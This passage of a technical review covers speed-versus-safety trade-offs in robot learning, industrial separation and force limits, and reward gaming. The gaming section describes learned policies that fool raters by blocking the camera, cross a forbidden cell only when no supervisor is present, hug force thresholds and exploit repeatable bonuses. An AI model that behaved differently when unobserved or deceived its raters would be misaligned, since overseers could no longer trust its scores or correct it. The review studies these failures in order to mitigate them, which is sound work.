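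Practice on the robot more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures at making espresso and folding button-up shirts, one of the hardest items in a varied set of laundry. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes used for packaging in a factory. None of these results includes a safety metric.

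The success label can strongly shape a robot's behaviour. Amin and colleagues changed the rule for folding a T-shirt so that the collar had to face up, and started each attempt from a position in which the policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Labelling every episode with a hard contact as a failure might similarly teach a robot to avoid them, provided hard contacts were common enough in the data, as the collar mistake was at the start.

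### When success and speed conflict

Success and speed tend to rise together when failures take a long time. A missed grasp leads to another attempt, and too many attempts lead to a timeout, so better grasping improves both success and speed. In box assembly, Amin and colleagues found that most failures at individual stages happened because the robot ran out of time. When success requires finishing within a time limit, a faster robot succeeds more often even if it makes just as many mistakes.

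Success rate and speed can move in opposite directions during training. The first round of practice at assembling boxes raised the success rate but lowered throughput, so the average attempt must have become longer. A second round raised the success rate further and brought throughput to about twice its starting level.

Speed and success conflict more directly when part of a task has a natural pace. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps an imitation policy for the movements and trains a second policy to choose their playback speed. Its reward adds $\alpha v^\beta$ to the success reward at each step, where $v$ is the speed multiplier. Across six tasks, three of them on a real two-armed robot, the robot worked more than 2.4 times as fast as with the original policy. In the almond-pouring task, it quickly opened the container and picked up a can of almonds, slowed down to pour,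 and then sped up again. Speeding up every movement by the same factor gave a worse combination of speed and success, especially in tasks such as pouring or moving a swinging tea bag.

Too large an exponent β made the robot favour speed over success. With β at zero, only discounting encouraged speed, and training became unstable. Humanoid relies on discounting successfully, but it also raises the playback rate directly, so its robot does not have to discover faster motion. The reward formula may have worsened the instability when β was zero. If an episode ends on completion, moving at speed $v$ shortens it from $T$ steps to $T/v$, and the speed terms add up to $\alpha T v^{\beta-1}$. When β is zero, that total is larger for a slower robot.

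Other teams get similar gains with little or no practice on the robot. *SpeedAug* (2025) first trains a policy on demonstrations played at many speeds, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best pace. On one real task, throughput rose 1.8-fold after 16 minutes of practice, with no loss of success. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward. A language model chooses whether to play each stretch of a demonstration at normal speed, 1.5 times or double, depending on how much detail the robot would miss. On three tasks with a real arm, its policies succeeded at least as often as those from other ways of speeding up demonstrations, and finished successful attempts sooner.

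In all of these methods, the robot slows down where moving too fast would make it fail the task. A robot rewarded for success and speed slows down to pour almonds because spilling them counts as failure. The reward gives it no incentive to slow down for a hand near the container unless hitting the hand also counts as failure.

### Hard limits and automatic success tests

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) hand much of the engineering to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. With some guidance from people, the agents first build a training environment for a task, including hard limits on where the robot may go and how it may move. Breaking a limit immediately fails the trial and triggers a reset. The agents also use a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write a program that checks whether each trial succeeded.

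For inserting a pin into a hole, this program checks visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. For threading a zip tie, it checks two camera views, because a single view could make a failed attempt look successful. The environment is then fixed. In the next stage, the agents try training methods on up to eight robot stations, but cannot change the success test or the limits.

The robots reached 99% success, with eight retries allowed, on tasks such as organising pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. Their success rate on first attempts may be lower. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded in only 44% of them would reach 99% within eight. In practice they are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong. Xiao and colleagues value that ability to recover, but each retry also brings more contact, which a count of eventual successes does not measure.

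The gripper limits its own force, so it stalls on a bad contact instead of damaging something. Because the robots work unattended, this protection is essential for the hardware, and nobody has to share the workspace during training. The agents' instructions require 100% success over 50 consecutive episodes and do not mention speed or harm. Xiao and colleagues report how quickly the agents reached their targets and how much robot time and computing they used, but not how often the robots broke the hard limits. A limit on the robot's own position would not detect a person who stepped inside the permitted area.

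### Learning from an operator's corrections

Operators who take over from a robot can supply labels that an automatic test misses. Humanoid plans to count these interventions as failures, whereas Amin and colleagues label the operator's corrections as positive. In π\*0.6, the value function labels the robot's own actions before the correction, so the action that made the operator step in gets a negative label only if the value function rates it as a setback to the task.

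Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use corrections as a limit on what the policy may do. A large vision-language-action model proposes each movement and stays unchanged throughout. A small policy adjusts the proposal to earn more reward, and a separate network predicts how an operator would have corrected it. For each of the $D$ numbers that make up a movement, this network gives the expected corrected value $\hat a_i$ and the usual spread of corrections $\sigma_i$. Training then keeps the policy's movement $a$ close to the predicted correction:

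$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose operators' corrections have a spread of 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another. Moving 0.15 away from the predicted correction adds 2.25 to the sum for the first joint but only 0.25 for the second. The policy must therefore follow the operators closely where their corrections agree, but can try to improve on them where they vary. A multiplier that depends on the situation enforces the limit, in the same way as the multipliers described earlier.

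The table compares this method with RLT, which stores the operator's correction in place of the model's proposal. The last two columns show the share of training time when the operator was in control.

| Task on a real robot | Success before | Success, BEE | Success, RLT | Operator control, BEE | Operator control, RLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
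| Hanging a snack packet | 0.0% | 85.0% | 21.7% | 17.0% | 62.1% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 65.3% | 85.3% |

Each success rate comes from 60 trials. All methods had the same small budget of 90 episodes; with about three times as much online data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger. Another method, which only imitated the corrections, lowered success on the charger from 90.0% to 63.3%. This suggests that a few inconsistent corrections make poor examples to copy. Amin and colleagues may still be right to label corrections as good, because they had far more data and combined the corrections with the robot's own experience.

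The operators in this study took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it could not recover from, so a falling intervention rate is not necessarily evidence of safety. Most of their corrections came during delicate contact, such as inserting the charger. Zhao, Yan and colleagues rewarded the robot for completing or aligning the task and did not measure collisions or forces.

The method might also handle dangerous moments badly. An operator pulling the arm away from a person may go left one time and right the next. A model that predicts a single average correction and a spread around it would then place the average near the middle, possibly towards the person, and the large spread would loosen the limit. Zhao, Yan and colleagues also say the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse, as they would be for rare dangers.

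### Counting collisions with a person

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested two real robot arms with a real person at a shared table. The robots learned by imitation, without a reward. Unlike the other teams, the researchers recorded three things separately for each step of a task: whether the robot handled the object correctly, whether it acted in the right order or followed the person's cue, and whether it avoided hitting the person or anything they held. A trial succeeded only if every step passed on all three counts.

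Researchers trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 demonstrations per task. In one version of the demonstrations, a person worked alongside the robot, and in the other, the robot worked alone. They then ran 20 trials per task and condition with a person present. In tasks where the person and the robot worked in parallel, the models trained without a person present collided with the person much more often. A robot can therefore learn a task well in an empty workspace and still be unsafe to work beside.

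The team also counted conflicts, moments when the person's arm entered the robot's working area while the robot was acting. The wrist sensor in Humanoid's robot can register a conflict only if it ends in contact.

| Model trained with a person present | Sorting waste: conflicts | Robot gave way | Packing boxes: conflicts | Robot gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43 | 100% | 49 | 100% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 47 | 89% | 63 | 95% |

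The π0.5 model gave way in all 92 conflicts but succeeded in only 65% of the waste-sorting trials, where its failures were evidently mistakes in handling objects. A single success rate would not distinguish this robot from one that sorted perfectly but hit the person in a third of its trials. With no collisions in 92 conflicts, the true collision rate could still be up to about 3% per conflict.

This behaviour depended on what the operators had demonstrated. In an early version of waste sorting, they stopped the arm when the person approached, and the trained robot often hit the person. When they pulled the arm back instead, the robot learned to do the same. It was less reliable with two people at the table, a situation the demonstrations did not include. It avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts, and both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time.

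The safety label in these trials is still coarse. It does not record the force of a collision or how close the robot came to a person without touching them. In some tasks, Song and colleagues measured how quickly the robot responded to the person, but they did not report its overall speed.

Their demonstrations suggest that giving way adds about three seconds to a task. With a person present, the average demonstration of waste sorting took about 31 seconds instead of 28, and box packing took 48 instead of 45. The reward for π\*0.6 would subtract about 150 points for three extra seconds, if each of the robot's 50 control steps per second counts as one step. A policy that had learned to give way and was then trained on that reward would score higher by reaching past the person whenever it could do so without failing the task. Song and colleagues' definition of success would count a collision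 as a failure but would not reward keeping a wider distance. None of these teams tested whether a robot that had learned to give way would keep doing so after training for speed.

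## What slowing and stopping near people costs in production

Factories use a separate safety system, rather than a learned policy, to slow or stop the robot when someone comes near. This system is similar in purpose to the safety filters described earlier, and it acts whatever the policy would have done. The factory loses production time with each slowdown. Some of that loss depends on how fast people walk and how quickly machines can brake, and some comes from poor sensing or badly timed work.

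### Two ways to protect a person

Industrial standards describe two methods for robots that share a space with people. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it below a limit for each part of the body.

The rules for both methods are now in ISO 10218-2, the international standard for installing industrial robots. Its current edition, from 2025, took many of the details from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Engineers still work from the older document, as in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used it for a cell that solders electric motors. The standard's distances are minimums. Engineers have to increase them to suit the sensors and risks at each site, according to *Learning-Based Safety-Aware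 Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025).

### How much space a faster robot needs

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop if a person comes closer than the distance

$$S = v_h t_s + b + (v_h + v_r)\,t_r + C + z_r + z_s$$

The table explains each term and gives the value that Kim and colleagues used.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
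|---|---|---|
| $v_h$ | Speed of the person | 2 m/s |
| $v_r$ | Speed of the robot | Varies |
| $t_r$ | Time the system takes to react | 0.1 s |
| $t_s$ | Time the robot then takes to stop | 0.01 s |
| $b$ | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.005 m |
| $C$ | Allowance for a body part that reaches in before the sensor detects it | 0.21 m |
| $z_r$, $z_s$ | Errors in the measured positions of robot and person | 0.001 m, 0.05 m |

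With these values, a robot moving at 0.25 metres per second needs 0.51 metres of space, and one moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.59. The difference is only 0.08 metres because the stopping time and braking distance are the same at both speeds. To stop from 1 metre per second in a hundredth of a second, an arm would have to brake at about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

Suppose instead that the arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared, as in the earlier safety filter example, and the other values stay the same.

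| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.25 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement while the robot brakes | 25.0 cm | 100.0 cm |
| Robot's braking distance | 1.6 cm | 25.0 cm |
| Movement of both before braking starts | 22.5 cm | 30.0 cm |
| Reach allowance and position errors | 26.1 cm | 26.1 cm |
| Total | 75.2 cm | 181.1 cm |

The faster robot needs about 2.4 times as much space. Most of the difference comes from the person walking while the robot brakes. Only stronger brakes, a lighter arm or a lower speed can reduce the values in the first two rows, so better sensors will not shrink them.

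The last two rows depend largely on sensing and computing. Another tenth of a second of delay would add 22.5 centimetres at the lower speed and 30 at the higher. These rows make up about 65% of the slow robot's distance but only 31% of the fast one's, so better sensing shortens the slow robot's distance by a larger proportion.

### Ten motors under three strategies

Kim and colleagues measured how slowing and stopping affected production at a factory run by their employer, the robot maker Neuromeka. Two robot arms picked up motor cores, inserted cables and soldered them. With no fence around them, the arms made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes while workers came and went with parts. The arms combined fixed motions with policies trained by imitation. The team had also tried reinforcement learning on the real robot, but exploration repeatedly damaged the tips of the soldering iron and cables.

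A laser scanner in the corner of the cell recorded the surroundings. Ten times a second, a neural network estimated which parts of the space contained an obstacle. The robot stopped if it detected something in the area where the arms worked. It slowed to 70% of its normal speed if it detected something only in the surrounding zone, which reached 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table.

The team recorded the laser scans and the robot's motion while the cell made 10 motors with workers present. They then replayed the recording on a computer to calculate how much time each strategy would have added compared with never slowing down.

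| Strategy | Added production time |
|---|---|
| Learned monitor with fixed slowdown and stop zones | 9% |
| Stop zone around each part of the arm that grows with its speed | 11% |
| Immediate stop for any laser return within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |

At the cell's normal pace of 159 seconds per motor, these come to about 14, 17 and 37 extra seconds. More than half of the time lost under the simplest strategy was therefore avoidable in principle. The replay did not include a system with perfect sensing, so it does not show how much of the remaining 9% was unavoidable.

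The comparison also changes two things at once, because the learned monitor is better at telling people from clutter and also slows the robot in places where the simple rule stops it. Adding a slowdown zone to the simple rule might have recovered some of the lost time without any learning. The 11% figure is probably too low for an arm with ordinary brakes, because the formula uses a very short stopping time. A replay also cannot show how workers would have moved around a robot that behaved differently.

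Downtime does not measure protection either, because a monitor that never detected anyone would add no production time. Kim and colleagues trained their monitor on simulated boxes that stood in for people. They also trained it on less than eight minutes of real scans with nobody present, which reduced its false alarms. They do not report how often it missed a person. They describe it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and say certification would require more rigorous validation against the industrial standards.

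Even the slowest strategy might be worthwhile for the factory. One operator used to run a coating machine, solder the motors and inspect them in turn, which took about 319 seconds per motor. With the robot soldering, all three jobs can happen at the same time, and the team estimates 160 to 176 seconds per motor. A 23% delay would lengthen the robot's own cycle to about 196 seconds, still well below 319.

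### The energy of a possible blow

The cell also used force limiting in case a person and an arm touched. Kim and colleagues calculated the kinetic energy at the end of each arm at the reduced speed and compared it with published limits for a blunt blow to a body part that is free to move. The peak was 0.295 joules, almost the same as the energy budget in Mulkana and colleagues' safety filter.

| Body part | Limit | Share of limit used |
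|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% |
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% |

The team left the face out of its main assessment because the ends of the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below the head of an average person standing. Someone who bends down to look at a motor could put their face in that range. Slowing to 43% of normal speed, instead of 70%, would meet the limit for the face. A movement that takes 10 seconds at normal speed would then take about 23 seconds near a person instead of 14.

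Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the peak at full speed would be about 0.60 joules, which is over the limit for the hand. Protection therefore depends on the monitor detecting the person and slowing the arm in time. The limits also assume a blunt impact, but one of the arms carries a hot soldering iron, which could cause a burn or a puncture even at an energy below the limit.

As with braking, better sensing cannot remove the trade-off between speed and impact energy, but an arm with a lower effective mass can ease it. If the part that strikes a hand has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, it can move at up to 0.7 metres per second within the 0.49-joule limit. At 1 kilogram, it can move at up to about 0.99 metres per second.

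### Choosing work away from the person

A robot can also avoid slowdowns by doing something else while a person is nearby. Faroni and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that put small items into any of four boxes while an operator packed, inspected and refilled them. The safety system lowered the arm's speed in steps as the operator came closer, with thresholds between 0.6 and 1.6 metres.

The reward is the speed that the safety system still allows. Let $s$ be the permitted share of normal speed, which depends on the robot's position $x_r$ and the person's position $x_h$. At time $t$, the robot picks the task $u$ that gives the highest expected total over the next $w$ seconds:

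$$\max_u\; \mathbb{E}\left[\int_t^{t+w} s(x_r, x_h)\,dt'\right]$$

The robot first chose boxes at random for about 90 minutes. A neural network then learned from that data to predict the average permitted speed from the positions and destinations of the robot and the operator. The robot used these predictions to choose the available box with the highest predicted speed. For this method, $w$ was about 14 seconds, the average length of a task. Another version also simulated sequences of later choices.

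In one test, the operator replaced each box as soon as it was full, so all four were always available. In the other, the operator left full boxes in place until all four were full, so the robot had fewer and fewer boxes to choose from. The table gives the average time per task, with the average speed as a share of normal speed in brackets.

| How the robot chose | Boxes always available | Choices run out |
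|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s (0.60) | 24.9 s (0.59) |
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s (0.55) | 27.1 s (0.54) |
| Farthest from the operator's current position | 24.5 s (0.60) | 25.1 s (0.59) |
| Highest predicted speed | 18.6 s (0.74) | 20.2 s (0.68) |
| Predicted speed, looking further ahead | 20.3 s (0.72) | 20.7 s (0.66) |

Choosing boxes by predicted speed cut the time per task by 25% when all the boxes were available and by 19% when not all were. The safety rules and the arm's top speed stayed the same, so the lost time came from poor scheduling. Choosing the box farthest from the operator did not help, because the operator had often moved by the time the robot got there. Looking further ahead gave no extra benefit, partly because the robot had only about four seconds to search and the operator kept moving in the meantime.

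In the two-route example earlier, the robot scored highest by taking the riskier route because it was faster. Here, the safety system slows the robot near people, so the robot can finish sooner by keeping away from them. A penalty for each time step could similarly lead a policy trained by reinforcement learning to keep away, provided that people were present and the safety system was running during training, so that the robot experienced the slowdowns.

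The alignment is only partial, because the robot gains nothing from keeping a wider distance once the operator is beyond the outermost threshold. Faroni and colleagues reported task time and permitted speed, but not the closest approach, any contacts or how safe the operator felt. A higher permitted speed suggests that the robot and operator spent more time apart, because the safety system sets that speed by distance.

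The method needs predictable work and a choice of tasks. The operator pressed a button at the start of each operation, so the robot could predict roughly where they would go next. The motor cell offers much less choice, because the arms have to insert a cable before they can solder it. The predictions also have to match the safety system in use. In a simulation, choosing tasks by predicted speed cut the average task time from 20.1 seconds to 17.7. With a network trained on distance thresholds 20% too large, the average fell only to 19.3 seconds, so most of the benefit was lost.

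### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An arm bolted to a table can cut its power and lock its joints in an emergency, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's own account of its safety work, describes an earlier version of its humanoid, Digit, with a safety controller outside the robot. If communication with the robot failed, Digit fell over, so the safety equipment created a new hazard.

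Agility Robotics later put a safety computer inside Digit and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that this gives Digit time to reach a stable position. The company still kept these robots behind barriers because of the risks from their motion and balance.

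A falling robot can release far more energy than a moving arm. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres releases about 410 joules, well over a thousand times the peak energy in the motor cell. A person underneath would not absorb all of it, but limits designed for a light touch from an arm offer little protection against a falling robot.

Agility unveiled its Digit 5 robot in September 2026 and designed it to work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, which says that the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so it is less likely to fall and falls with less energy if it does.

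Agility's goal is what it calls *cooperative safety*, in which people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance. In Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise of Agility contrasted this with collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time. Digit 5 therefore depends mainly on separation, and handing someone an item would be outside Agility's goal.

Barriers take up floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse cannot put a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres).

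There is little public evidence about Digit 5's safety. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models had to stay behind barriers, so we can learn little from those hours about working beside people. *Built for the Real World* gives no stopping time, detection rate or estimate of lost production. It also says that experts are still writing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

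The missing stopping time matters because the separation formula includes the distance a person covers while the robot stops. If the robot takes one second to kneel, a person approaching at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres, before any allowance for reaction time or sensor error. The robot may not be able to see that far at a blind corner. Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a hand-held stop control and on systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. A sensor on the far side of the corner could detect the person earlier, but the robot would still need the same time to kneel.

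## How a learned policy can game the safety term

Reward gaming means scoring well on the written reward while failing its purpose, and it doesn't require intent. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and the safety term is part of that score. The term reflects only what a sensor, a program or a person can record, so a policy can improve the record without making anyone safer.

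The best-known robotic example concerns success rather than safety. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements to train a simulated claw to grasp objects. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, a person repeatedly compared two video clips, shown from a single angle, and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be grasping the object. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped raters judge depth. A rater using one camera to judge how far a gripper stays from someone's face could make the same mistake.

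### When a measure of harm can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They compare the reward the designer writes, called the *proxy*, with a true reward that captures what the designer wants. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy π under each. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

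$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and worsens the real outcome.

Suppose the proxy penalizes contacts above 50 newtons and the true reward penalizes injuries. In a thousand handovers, one policy makes 20 hard contacts with the flat of the gripper and injures nobody. Another makes five hard contacts, but it carries screwdrivers point first and injures one person. The proxy gives the second policy a higher score. Force and injury might be correlated across most other policies, but ranking one pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to make the proxy hackable.

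A proxy can leave something out without reversing the true ranking of outcomes. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom misses some differences but never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic does reverse it, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission causes no reversal if everything left out matters less in total than any one thing left in. A safety term based on force alone is unlikely to meet this condition, since it leaves out cuts, trapped fingers and blows to the eye.

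For policies that may act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The argument is simplest when a robot can pick a policy at random at the start of each episode. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and a third policy scores 40% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but 60% on the true reward. A robot that follows the best policy in half of its episodes and the worst in the other half scores 50% on both. This mixture therefore ranks above the third policy on the proxy but below it on the true reward. Such a mixture exists whenever the third policy's two percentages differ.

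The problem remains even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. When the set of policies is finite, as when a designer chooses among ten finished policies, some useful proxy without reversals almost always exists, although it may not be the one the designer wrote. A training algorithm that adjusts millions of continuous network weights searches an infinite set, so this result does not apply to it.

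The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because a reversed pair may involve strange behaviour that no robot would learn. They recommend testing policies trained on learned rewards before deployment, and suggest constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative to maximising a single reward. However, a constrained method needs a safety cost, which is also a proxy for harm, so a policy can game it in the same ways while staying within the limit.

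A simulator can also reverse the real-world ranking of two policies, for example if a simulated palm is softer than a real one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same definition to a simulator and the real world, and proves a similar result for large sets of policies. Even for finite sets, it finds no general guarantee that a useful simulator without such reversals exists.

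### Correlation before and after training

A safety measure that is only correlated with harm can still be useful, but the correlation depends on the behaviour over which it is measured. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use a definition of gaming that accounts for this. They start from a *reference policy*, such as one copied from human operators, and measure the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward in the situations it encounters. Gaming occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

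Suppose careful operators demonstrate a handover and nearly all contact happens at the gripper. In these demonstrations, force at the wrist correlates closely with harm. After training for speed, the robot swings its elbow through the space where people stand. A blow from the elbow does not register at the wrist, so the correlation no longer holds, and the recorded safety cost may fall while the danger rises.

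### Six routes to a good safety score

The table lists ways a policy could satisfy a safety term without being safe. The last column gives the strongest evidence for each.

| Route | How the score improves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | A robot that avoids the task avoids contact | Observed in simulation |
| Ending the episode early | A violation stops further penalties | Possible in principle; one simulated failure fits |
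| Keeping hazards out of the sensor's view | The system records no violation | Observed in a simulated grid world |
| Staying just under a threshold | Near-violations cost nothing | Observed in simulation |
| Collecting a bonus for gentle contact | Needless touching earns points | Possible in principle; similar cases in video games |
| Looking safe to the rater | The rater approves a dangerous motion | Possible in principle; observed in simulation for success |

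There appears to be no well-documented case of a physical robot gaming a safety term in any of these ways. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the hardware studies described earlier recorded little about safety beyond the terms used in training.

In the button task, the policy gamed the safety term by doing nothing. In Hao's preliminary runs, training reached a point where every episode ended in a collision, and the policy may have been gaming the term by ending episodes early.

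*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses several tasks, including a grid world called Absent Supervisor, where the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. Crossing it always counts against the robot's true performance, but the reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. An ordinary learning algorithm learned to cross the cell when the supervisor was absent. A physical robot could do something similar by shifting contact from its gripper to its forearm, where a wrist sensor can't detect it.

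When a safety cost starts only at a threshold, the policy can learn to stay just below it. If the cost starts at 50 newtons and pressing harder saves time, training moves the force up to about 49 newtons. With a sensor that reads 5 newtons low, the actual force could then reach about 54 newtons. Hao's simulated arm did the equivalent with distance when it passed just outside the pillars.

The bonus for gentle contact in Mulkana and colleagues' reward could encourage a robot to delay finishing if an episode continued after the first touch. At the safety weight they chose, a touch of 10 newtons earns 80 points, and reaching the object earns 500. A robot that finished at once would earn 580. One that rested its gripper on the palm without finishing would earn 80 points per step and pass 580 on the eighth step, even after discounting. Nothing in their results suggests that this happened. Subtracting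 points for force, with no bonus for touching, would remove the incentive.

Policies have exploited repeatable bonuses of this kind in games. Dharna and colleagues describe *StarCraft II* agents that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which regenerate. The agents left damaged enemies alive, waited for the shields to recover and attacked again.

A policy can fool raters more easily if they tend to approve, as the prompted participants in the virtual workshop did. A policy trained on labels from such raters would get few corrections for motions that only looked safe.

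### The wrong drawer

Few cases of reward gaming on physical robots from 2025 and 2026 are documented. The clearest, from *CriticHack*, involves the task reward rather than a safety term. The team trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Some policies were trained with rewards from the learned model Robometer, and others with the simulator's own record of task completion. The team then ran them on a real Franka arm. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

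| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled the errors, but the success rate also rose, so a designer who tracked only that rate would have seen an improvement. The trials recorded which drawer moved, not collisions or contact force.

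Robometer looked accurate beforehand. It scored the success above the failure 85% of the time when given one of each from the starting policy in simulation. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The 85% figure hid this weakness because most failures made hardly any progress and were easy to recognise.

*CriticHack* explains the result with a formula for an idealised form of training that rewards the policy but penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. If $p_0(c)$ is the starting probability of outcome $c$, training changes it to

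$$p(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta}]}$$

where $R$ is the reward for a run and a smaller β allows a larger change. At first, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the runs it can replace. Wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.61 and all runs averaged 0.32, so both successes and wrong-drawer runs replaced runs in which the robot achieved little.

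The same formula can be applied to an imperfect safety penalty. In this invented example, a safe handover earns 1 point, an unsafe one earns 0.5 and a failed one earns nothing.

| Outcome | Before training | Mild training (β = 1) | Strong training (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 20% | 37% | 91% |
| Unsafe success | 20% | 22% | 7% |
| Failure | 60% | 41% | 2% |

The penalty halves the reward for an unsafe success, but such a success still scores better than the average run, so mild training makes unsafe successes slightly more common. Strong training then makes them less common. If the reward model failed to detect the danger and gave safe and unsafe successes 1 point each, strong training would make almost half of all handovers unsafe.

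*CriticHack* turns this into a check that a team can run before training. The team runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores them with the reward model and compares the averages. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine simulated studies, although two of the predictions came after training. It needed 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. It is less suited to rare danger, because if one run in 1,000 is unsafe, there is a 60% chance that 512 runs include no unsafe example.

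The correction in the last row of the drawer table works in simulation. After each run, the software returns objects the instruction does not name to their starting positions, redraws the images and scores them again, so opening the wrong drawer earns no credit. This would be a poor way to detect harm to a bystander, because moving a struck hand back to its starting position would remove the evidence of the blow from the images.

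### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A designer who sees a policy gaming its reward usually edits the formula and trains again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this process. They keep the hand-written reward and train a network to supply a correction $g$:

$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

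Here the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$. In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward. A rater then compares its runs with runs from a reference policy, which need not be very good. The correction trains on three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{+} + \lambda_2 L^{-}$$

The first term makes the repaired reward match the rater's choices. $L^{+}$ penalizes corrections to the rewards of pairs of runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. $L^{-}$ applies to pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, and penalizes changes to the preferred run's reward, so most of the correction lowers the reward of the other run. If a robot had learned to rest its gripper on a person's palm, comparisons with normal handovers would lower the reward for that behavior and leave the rest of the formula mostly unchanged.

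Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems. In one, a reward for average traffic speed led automated cars to block a motorway's on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't merge and slow the traffic. The others involved insulin doses, pandemic restrictions and watering tomatoes in a grid world. The researchers averaged three training runs per method. After two repairs, their method beat every alternative on three problems and matched the best one on the traffic problem. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives and outperformed the reference policy on all four.

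The preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, with some random errors, and none of the tasks involved a robot near a person. Human raters would also miss some things, such as contact force. The repaired reward is guaranteed to lead to a policy at least as good as the reference only under strong assumptions, including error-free preferences, and only once the policy stops changing between rounds. More training on a finished reward can still make the results worse, as it eventually did in the insulin task.

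### Training against the worst plausible reward

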